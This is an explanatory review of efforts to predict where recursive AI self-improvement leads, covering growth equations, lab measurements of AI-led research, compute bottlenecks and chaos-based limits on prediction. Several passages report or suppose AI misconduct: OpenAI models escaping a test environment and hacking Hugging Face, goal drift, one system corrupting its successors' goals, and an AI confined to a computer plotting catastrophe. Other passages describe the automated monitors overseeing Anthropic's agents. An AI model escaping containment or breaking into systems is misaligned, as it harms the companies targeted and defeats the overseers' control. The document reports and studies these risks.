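# Predicting the Long-Run Outcome of Recursive Self-Improvement in AI

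## What would have to be predicted

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the same work. The companies that train the largest language models already use them to write code, run experiments and find faults in the models that come next. If this continues, AI systems will do more of the work of designing their successors, with less human involvement. Predicting the long-run outcome means predicting how capable the later systems become, what goals they pursue, and who or what ends up in control. Most predictions are high-level forecasts of broad features, such as speed or control, and do not trace the individual steps.

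The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind.

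Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument has an implicit step, in which the design process repeats. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and the chain continues only if each system is better than the last at AI research in particular. Good's premises support the first link quite well, but they give no reason to expect the tenth improvement to be as large as the first or to arrive as quickly. Ord also counts a chain whose gains soon fizzle out as recursive self-improvement.

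Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, lists this forecast as closed and incorrect. The missed date does not refute his argument, which was that an intelligence explosion would follow once the machine existed. He called the machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He assumed this docility in his argument.

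### What counts as one round

A round is one pass through the loop, from a system to the improved system it helps produce. The system may edit its own files, so that the edited version is the next system. Or it may design and train a separate successor, which inherits code, training data and design choices from it and learns the rest from scratch. Ord includes both, as well as cases in which people still do almost all of the work.

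In those last cases, a whole laboratory improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the building of a large model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what to try). A new model speeds up some of this work, the staff and the model together produce the next one, and the round ends when the staff start using it. The slowest remaining step then limits the pace. At Anthropic that step was human review of code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The article cites Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did 80% of a laboratory's work instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, the laboratory would work five times as fast.

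Generation time is the calendar time one round takes. Ten rounds take a decade if the generation time is one year, but only ten months if it is one month. A forecast for ten years from now can therefore be about very different systems than a forecast for ten rounds from now, and people who discuss the long run do not always say which they mean.

A second confusion is that people who agree about what the systems do can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started, because they define it differently. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes it as an AI system improving itself with little or no help from humans. It has not begun in this narrow sense, and *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic agrees. It is under way in Ord's wide sense.

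### Capability, goals and the point of no return

A prediction of the outcome has to cover at least how capability grows, what goals the later systems pursue, and when the result becomes too hard to change.

Capability seems the easiest of these to predict because it can be measured, though there is no agreed unit. Ord notes that recent growth models often track how efficiently AI uses computing power, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, and says they really describe an explosion of labour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, where lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he gives the logarithm of this measure as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models, which show striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.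 He adds that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. So a forecaster could have predicted perplexity correctly without knowing what the models would be able to do.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

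There is no curve like this for goals. The first systems have starting goals, which their designers may have intended or which may be an accident of training. Later systems may inherit those goals or depart from them through goal drift, an unintended change from round to round. The change could also be deliberate. Ord warns that a single system whose goals conflict with those of its makers could corrupt all later systems. Researchers have to infer goals mostly from behaviour, and a system that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another.

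Finally, a prediction would have to say when the outcome becomes fixed, which is usually called lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a workable test for one kind of outcome. Humanity's loss of influence over its future counts as permanent only once no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this test as long as people keep both the right to take the decisions back and institutions that can do it.

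In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They concede that if everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. But people and institutions would not keep pace, so they expect hard-to-reverse decisions to arrive faster than anyone can think them through. They also argue that a perfectly obedient AI system could help whoever controls it seize power, so the outcome depends on more than whether AI systems have the right goals. Knowing the capability and goals of the later systems would therefore not be enough to predict the outcome.

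OpenAI's recent history shows how a forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another. In October 2025, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) recounts, its chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had one. By then its models had also escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman's forecast concerned ability only. Anybody who had added the natural assumption that such assistants would stay within the limits of their assignments would have been right about capability and wrong about conduct. (Conduct is only a clue to goals, and the break-in does not by itself establish what the systems were aiming at.)

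### A 1% difference after ten rounds

Whether a long process is predictable depends on what each round does to small differences. The table compares two runs of the same process, identical except that some quantity starts at 100 in one and at 101 in the other. It gives the results after ten rounds under three different rules, as percentages of the original 100.

| What each round does | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
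|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the gap | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Keeps the gap and adds a fresh, independent error of 1% (typical added error shown) | 1% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Doubles the gap | 2% | 32% | 1,024% |

If a 1% gap halves in each of ten rounds, about a thousandth of it remains, since 2^10 is 1,024. If it doubles each round, it grows to about ten times the original quantity. If each round instead adds an independent 1% error, the errors partly cancel, and their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching about 3.2% after ten. If those errors were all in the same direction, they would add up to 10%.

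The gap between two runs can halve each round when something pulls both towards the same value. Suppose the runs start at 100 and 101, and each round moves them halfway to 50. After ten rounds they stand at 50.049 and 50.050, so a forecaster who didn't know about the initial 1% difference would have lost almost no accuracy. The value 50 is an attractor, a state towards which a process moves from many starting points. All the starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction.

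With a second attractor at 200, runs that start below 100.5 head for 50 and runs that start above it head for 200. The rule within each basin is as gentle as before, but the runs that start at 100 and 101 now finish at about 50 and about 200. If a chance event at the beginning made the difference between 100 and 101, that event settled the outcome. This is called path dependence, because the result depends on which early events happened. Accumulating errors produce a milder form of it, because nothing pulls a run back from where its early errors pushed it.

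The doubling rule gives sensitive dependence, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the result. The effect on a forecast depends on how large the gap between two runs is relative to the runs. If both runs also double every round, the gap grows about a thousandfold but is still only 1% of either run, so a forecast of their size remains as good as it was. The forecast gets worse when the gap grows faster than the quantity being forecast.

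Much of the dispute about recursive self-improvement is over which of these rules applies to which quantity. Someone who believes that all routes run into the same physical ceiling thinks capability has an attractor, and so expects laboratories that start with different capabilities to end up with similar ones. The same person can consistently believe that each system passes on its goals with small errors that accumulate, or that a few early choices determine which of several very different futures follows. Goals aren't measured in percentages, so the arithmetic is an analogy when applied to them, and part of the dispute is over whether the analogy is a good one.

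### What the laboratories had reported by late 2026

The two most detailed accounts of AI doing AI research are self-reports from companies that sell AI, and both describe work that people supervise.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did 26% of the measured work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90%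 of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The 26% is hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that any such figure can mislead because AI changes which work a company does. If cheap agents run thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, AI's share of the work rises, but the laboratory may be hardly any faster.

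Supervision also needs a closer look because most of it is automatic at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an online monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators who could check these numbers.

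OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces a research intern, meaning a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases its claim to have reached this goal on its own measurements. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale or deploy a system, and the company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives some of those figures. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although agents rarely do high-level planning. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

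An outside estimate followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had been given unusually deep access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the speed-up can continue. The estimate fits METR's earlier criticism, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

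METR's finding concerns only capability, the most measurable part of the process, yet it surprised specialists who were forecasting less than a year ahead. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt may yet prove nearly right, since the top of his range is the bottom of METR's.

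## Mathematical models of growth over successive rounds

Growth models try to predict capability over many rounds from a few quantities that researchers can estimate now. A common starting point is this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability or efficiency of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly that rate depends on A. If r is exactly 1, doubling A also doubles its rate of growth, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Ord includes the takeoff forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario among the recent work that uses equations of this general kind.

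Ord also shows how to derive the equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this version A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, technology therefore grows more slowly than exponentially.

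The result can change once AI does the research. Let C be the computing power devoted to research and A the efficiency with which AI uses it. The AI workforce is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this becomes the first equation, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. So r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra research from a larger AI workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

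Computer scientists had built models like this decades earlier. In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 version, as Ord presents it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. (In the notation above, r is 2.) Hans Moravec found in 1999 and 2003 that speed would still become infinite in finite time if it grew quadratically rather than exponentially from one generation of computers to the next, but not if it grew linearly.

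### How much depends on r

Nobody knows λ or β precisely, and small errors in them matter more in longer-range forecasts. The table shows the total time needed for 3, 10 and 30 doublings at three values of r, measured in multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| Doublings | Increase in A | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 13.9 | 10 | 7.5 |
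| 30 | about 1 billion times | 97.5 | 30 | 13.1 |
| Unlimited | infinite | never | never | 14.9 |

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is about 7% longer at r = 0.9 and 7% shorter at r = 1.1. The total time for three doublings differs by only 15% between the two cases, a gap that noisy data could easily hide, but the total for thirty differs more than sevenfold. If the first doubling takes six months, the thirtieth is complete after 49 years at r = 0.9 and after six and a half years at r = 1.1. At r = 1.1, A becomes infinite about a year later.

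Lowering β from 0.7 to 0.5, with λ unchanged, is enough to raise r from 0.9 to 1.1. A forecaster who misjudged β by this much would have the wrong growth rule, which is a different problem from sensitive dependence on the starting state.

### Why the length of each round matters

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. The date at which A becomes infinite shows only that the equation must stop matching reality before then. He still thinks it is worth asking what singular growth would require, and concludes that it would take much more than r being above 1.

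He begins with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), in which the growth rate can be any function of A. A takes time dA/f(A) to grow by a small amount dA. If the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity is finite, it gives the time until the singularity. He calls this requirement of a finite sum the blow-up condition. Every power of A with an exponent above 1 meets it, but A log A does not. Under A log A, growth is superexponential, and the number of digits in A grows exponentially, but A remains finite on every date.

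The rule A log A could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other. But a small change in the function restores exponential or singular growth, so this middle case would have little practical importance if the equation described AI research correctly.

AI research proceeds in rounds, since an improved model can't help with research until it is finished, but the equation treats research as continuous. Ord therefore replaces the equation with a step rule, in which each round adds f(A) to A. If f(A) is A^2 and A starts at 2, A grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over four rounds. The same function gives singular growth in continuous time, but it can't in rounds, because A starts finite and each round adds a finite amount.

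The number of rounds that fit into a given period depends on generation time. If no round is shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can take place before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the first round takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Infinitely many rounds don't fit into any finite period if they shorten too slowly. For example, if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, though so slowly that the first million rounds would take only about 14 years.

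Ord combines these points in a theorem. Growth over successive rounds is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in A have an infinite sum. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. For example, if each round multiplied A by 2^A but the rounds shortened only as 1/n, there would be no singularity. If the nth round added only 1/n to A but the rounds shortened as 1/n^1.01, there would be one.

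### Growth after generation time reaches a floor

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. It takes decades to develop a successor to the lithography process that prints today's most advanced chips, and months to design better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model). An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it act) in seconds. But a better scaffold improves only a small part of the whole system, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

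Once generation time stops falling, growth may become exponential. If rounds reach a minimum length of one month and each multiplies A by 1.2, A doubles every 3.8 months for as long as those figures hold. In Ord's sketch of an explosion with such a minimum, growth begins as an exponential at the speed of human research, becomes superexponential as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential, and levels off as A approaches a ceiling.

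This makes the middle of the process more predictable than the table of r values suggests. If the gain per round is constant, a forecaster who knew that gain and the shortest possible generation time could extend an exponential curve. But if the gain also rises, growth remains superexponential even with rounds of fixed length. The theorem also doesn't determine the height of the ceiling. The physics of computing could set it, or silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could impose a limit far below what is physically possible. The ceiling could even depend on flaws in the first system. If so, two explosions with different starting systems could end at different levels, and capability would not have a single attractor.

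Data from the early rounds will not show which kind of growth is under way. Ord points out that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would, if the pattern continued, be superexponential but would not lead to a singularity, even though it looks like the start of one. Whether a singularity follows depends on all later rounds, which no measurement over a limited period can cover. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that the process could be unsafe even without a singularity, because research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

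### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR try to measure whether the current loop would keep progress accelerating if staff and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is roughly the condition that r is above 1 now, without assuming that r will stay there.

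Their test is whether the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first is the effect of more research effort on the efficiency of algorithms, including the way existing discoveries help or hinder later ones. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The second, the effect of better algorithms on capability, is 6.5 when they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third, the effect of capability on research effort, must therefore be above 1/6.5. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

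There is almost no direct evidence on this last number. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated the benefit at a factor of four. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. The loop therefore appears too weak to sustain acceleration, especially since they think the factor of four is very likely an overestimate.

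The 9% figure is an average, however, and they believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. If the benefit had reached only a factor of 1.3 halfway through those 16 points, the second half would have to supply the rest of the factor of four, or 15% per point, which is right at the threshold.

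The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. If this figure replaces the threefold one and input growth stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. The calculation shows that the loop is somewhere near the critical strength, but it is too rough to show on which side.

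Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. If two parts of training use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, eliminating the computing power needed for that part would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end unless AI also begins to improve the part that limits further gains. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer. A forecast of the growth of A could therefore be right for software and mathematics but wrong for almost all other fields.

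### Gain, hardness and delay

The mathematician Mikhail Burtsev asks a related question about small improvements. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), he supposes that a laboratory gets slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed and works out whether later rounds widen or narrow this lead. The answer depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ

where a is the gain in research productivity that a small rise in AI capability could bring, χ is the share of this gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the hardness of the frontier, meaning how fast research gets more difficult as capability rises. For example, a step in capability might offer a 30% gain in productivity, of which half survives, while making further research 10% harder. R is then 1.5. If R is above 1, the lead grows, and if it is below 1, the lead shrinks.

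R therefore determines whether a small gap in capability between two runs of the process widens or closes. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a widening gap means that the ratio between the two runs' capabilities is growing, as well as the absolute difference.

R does not depend on the general speed of research. More money, staff or computing power can make a laboratory faster without changing whether its lead grows, so rapid progress does not prove that R is above 1. The delay between an improvement and its effect on further research, which is close to what Ord calls generation time, limits how fast a lead can grow. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, however fast the laboratory works.

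Exchange between laboratories can also push R above 1. For example, two laboratories might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gain another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but the pair has a combined R of 1.1, which a forecaster who studied each laboratory separately would miss.

Burtsev simulates the process with a fixed limit on capability, which represents the best the current research paradigm can reach. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, halfway to that limit. He places artificial superintelligence (ASI), a much higher level of performance on the same tasks, at 80%. He sets the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and varies only the gain a.

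| Gain a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

He stresses that these are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. But they show why the later stages are harder to date than the earlier ones. Raising a from 0.5 to 15 brings AGI forward by about 17 years and ASI by about 69.

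All five runs approach the same limit because R drops below 1 near the frontier, where further progress becomes very difficult. This makes the model's endpoint easy to predict, though not its date. But the endpoint is predictable only because the model assumes a fixed limit. Burtsev notes that a new architecture or a theoretical breakthrough could move the limit, and that there could be several bursts of amplification, one for each paradigm.

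### Whether computing power stops the process

The derivation of r assumed that a larger AI workforce could keep making progress with a fixed amount of computing power. But researchers need computing power for experiments, and if experiments are indispensable, additional researchers will have to wait for them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, better thinking can largely replace experiments, but if it is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

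Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if the elasticity is above 1, explosive growth is possible under the same condition as before, that λ is larger than β. If it is below 1, computing power caps the research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then be explosive only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. They consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough for an explosion.

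The elasticity estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 firm-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If firms responded by using much more computing power per employee, that would suggest one can replace the other. The first version of the estimate compares computing power with staff directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

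The other version counts the number of experiments a firm can run at nearly the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though each unit of computing power has become cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two versions give opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right.

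The data provided little basis for choosing between them. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year that experiments used 90% of the computing power for research and development, and final training runs 10%. An incorrect ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong.

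So r can be above or below 1 depending on how one defines an experiment. Past data are also a poor guide because they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. AI systems doing research might be much better than people at designing small experiments that predict the results of large ones, or they might produce so many ideas that testing limits progress even more.

### How large a software explosion could be

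If software improvements alone can set off an intelligence explosion, its size depends on how much room for improvement there is. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated this size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* using a Monte Carlo simulation. They ran a model many times, each time drawing inputs at random from ranges they considered reasonable, to produce a spread of possible explosions. One input was the distance to the limits of software efficiency.

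They used the human brain as a reference point for this distance. They asked various people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large each gain could be, and had reviewers check the results. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two authors later conceded that the uncertainty about this input was far wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

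The concession matters because readers tend to take the spread of a simulation's results as the full range of what could happen, when it reflects only the ranges chosen for the inputs. The earlier table shows how much the result depends on one input, how far software efficiency can still rise. If it can rise a thousandfold, the process ends after ten doublings and takes less than twice as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 1.1. If it can rise a billionfold, the process takes more than seven times as long at r = 0.9.

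### The record of the world economy

Humanity provides the only long record of growth that feeds on itself in this way. More people and output have meant more inventions, which have supported still more people and output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the growth equation to about 2,000 years of world population and found r above 1. They predicted, evidently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The equation had described those 2,000 years well, but it failed within a decade of its publication. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

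*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a more careful version of the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. This version includes random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward. The estimated r is about 1.55. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe that output will be infinite. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could expand enormously or collapse.

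His simulations also show how much the timing of an explosion can depend on chance. He ran the fitted model forward twenty times from 10,000 BCE, and the runs differed only in their random shocks. In one run output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Someone in 10,000 BCE who knew the equation could have predicted that growth would accelerate, but not in which millennium.

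Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking its prediction of the next value. The model underestimated output during the industrial revolution, with the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 each above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and overestimated the four values since 1990. The range of 16 years either side of 2047 reflects only how precisely the data determine the median year if the model has the right form. The model's errors suggest that it does not, and a range that allowed for this would be wider.

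### What A measures, and what it leaves out

The main objection to all these models is that nobody agrees on what A should measure. Even if people agreed on which of two AI systems was more capable, they would still need to say by how much. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating of players, but Ord points out that their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have improved exponentially. Neither scale is wrong, but r is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Because r depends on the scale as well as the process, a forecaster who claims that progress is speeding up has to specify the scale.

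Whether growth is singular depends less on this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability at the tasks in question. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of tasks in the test, but it could still be worse than a person at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

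None of these equations has a term for the systems' goals, so a better measure of capability would not help predict them. Two laboratories could follow the same curve of A and end up with systems that pursue different goals. The closest term is Burtsev's χ, which can fall when human review delays the use of AI-generated research. In his model, a lower χ slows the growth of capability but does not affect the systems' goals. Ord's equations also have the same solution whether or not one system corrupts the goals of its successors.

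## Limits on prediction from chaos and computation

The growth models become unreliable over many rounds because nobody knows their inputs precisely or can be sure that the equations are right. In a chaotic system, long-range prediction fails even for someone who knows the exact equation, because small errors in the starting value grow. The standard example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it goes to 0.84, then 0.538, then 0.994, and never settles down. A run that starts from 0.301 stays close to the first run initially, but after eight steps the first is at 0.448 and the second is at 0.719, so the gap has grown from 0.001 to 0.271.

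A small gap grows almost fourfold in one step when x is near 0 or 1, and shrinks when x is near 0.5. On average it doubles with each step, so an error of one part in ten billion fills the whole range after about 33 steps (2^33 is about 8.6 billion). Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about three steps. Forecasting 66 steps instead of 33 would require measuring it ten billion times more precisely.

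Writing x as sin²(πa) shows why. Each step doubles a, and only the fractional part of a matters. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step uses up one digit of the starting value. Someone who knows 33 binary digits can forecast about 33 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast such gaps grow. After n steps, a tiny gap grows by a factor of about exp(λn). For this map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. A negative exponent means that gaps shrink. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which treats language models as dynamical systems, describes a positive exponent as a defining signature of chaos. A forecast lasts for roughly (1/λ) ln(E/e) steps, where e is the initial error and E is the largest acceptable error. Because the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the initial error, better measurement extends the forecast only a little.

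### Pinball and the limits of intelligence

The research organisation AI Impacts has investigated whether chaos limits what even a superintelligence could predict. In its main example, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing between three disks on a pinball table. He assumes a flat, frictionless table and disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm between them.

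Suppose the ball is a small distance d from where the forecaster thinks it is. It hits the disk, which has radius R, at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so by the time the ball has crossed the distance L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d with these measurements. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5^12, or about 244 million. An error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, so the forecaster no longer knows whether the ball will hit the next disk. A tenfold improvement in precision would add fewer than one and a half bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents further improvement beyond the atomic scale, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

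Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos would limit the predictions of even a superintelligence, which they define as having unlimited cognitive ability but still obeying the laws of physics. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could see the whole future because it knew every force and position in nature. Heninger and Johnson reply that all real knowledge is approximate, and that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives approximate predictions only for a short time. They put the limit for weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages for the location are more accurate.

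Chaos makes some stories about superintelligence implausible. In one kind of story, an AI system confined to a computer plans to cause a catastrophe through a long chain of events, starting with a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such plans ridiculous because some link in the chain would be chaotic. But it argues that this limit probably would not let people assisted by narrow AI keep up with a superintelligence, since people are also bad at many things that are not chaotic.

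### Predictable averages and deliberate control

Chaos often leaves the statistics of a system predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but anyone can safely predict that July will be warmer than January. The logistic map's statistics are predictable too. From almost any starting point, x is below 0.1 on about 20% of steps and between 0.45 and 0.55 on only about 6%. A forecaster who cannot predict x at step 1,000 can still give the correct odds that it will fall in a given range. Heninger and Johnson accept this and add that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns.

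Critics of the investigation objected more strongly to the inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them. His critics replied that this undermines his conclusion, since good players can keep a ball in play for a very long time without predicting twelve bounces. They also pointed to experimental fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple controllers confine a chaotic plasma.

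The logistic map shows why control can be easier than prediction. The value 0.75 maps to itself, but any small deviation from it doubles at each step, so without correction x soon moves far from 0.75. Someone who can measure x to within 0.001 and nudge it back after every step can keep it near 0.75 indefinitely. Without the nudges, the same precision would allow a forecast of only about ten steps.

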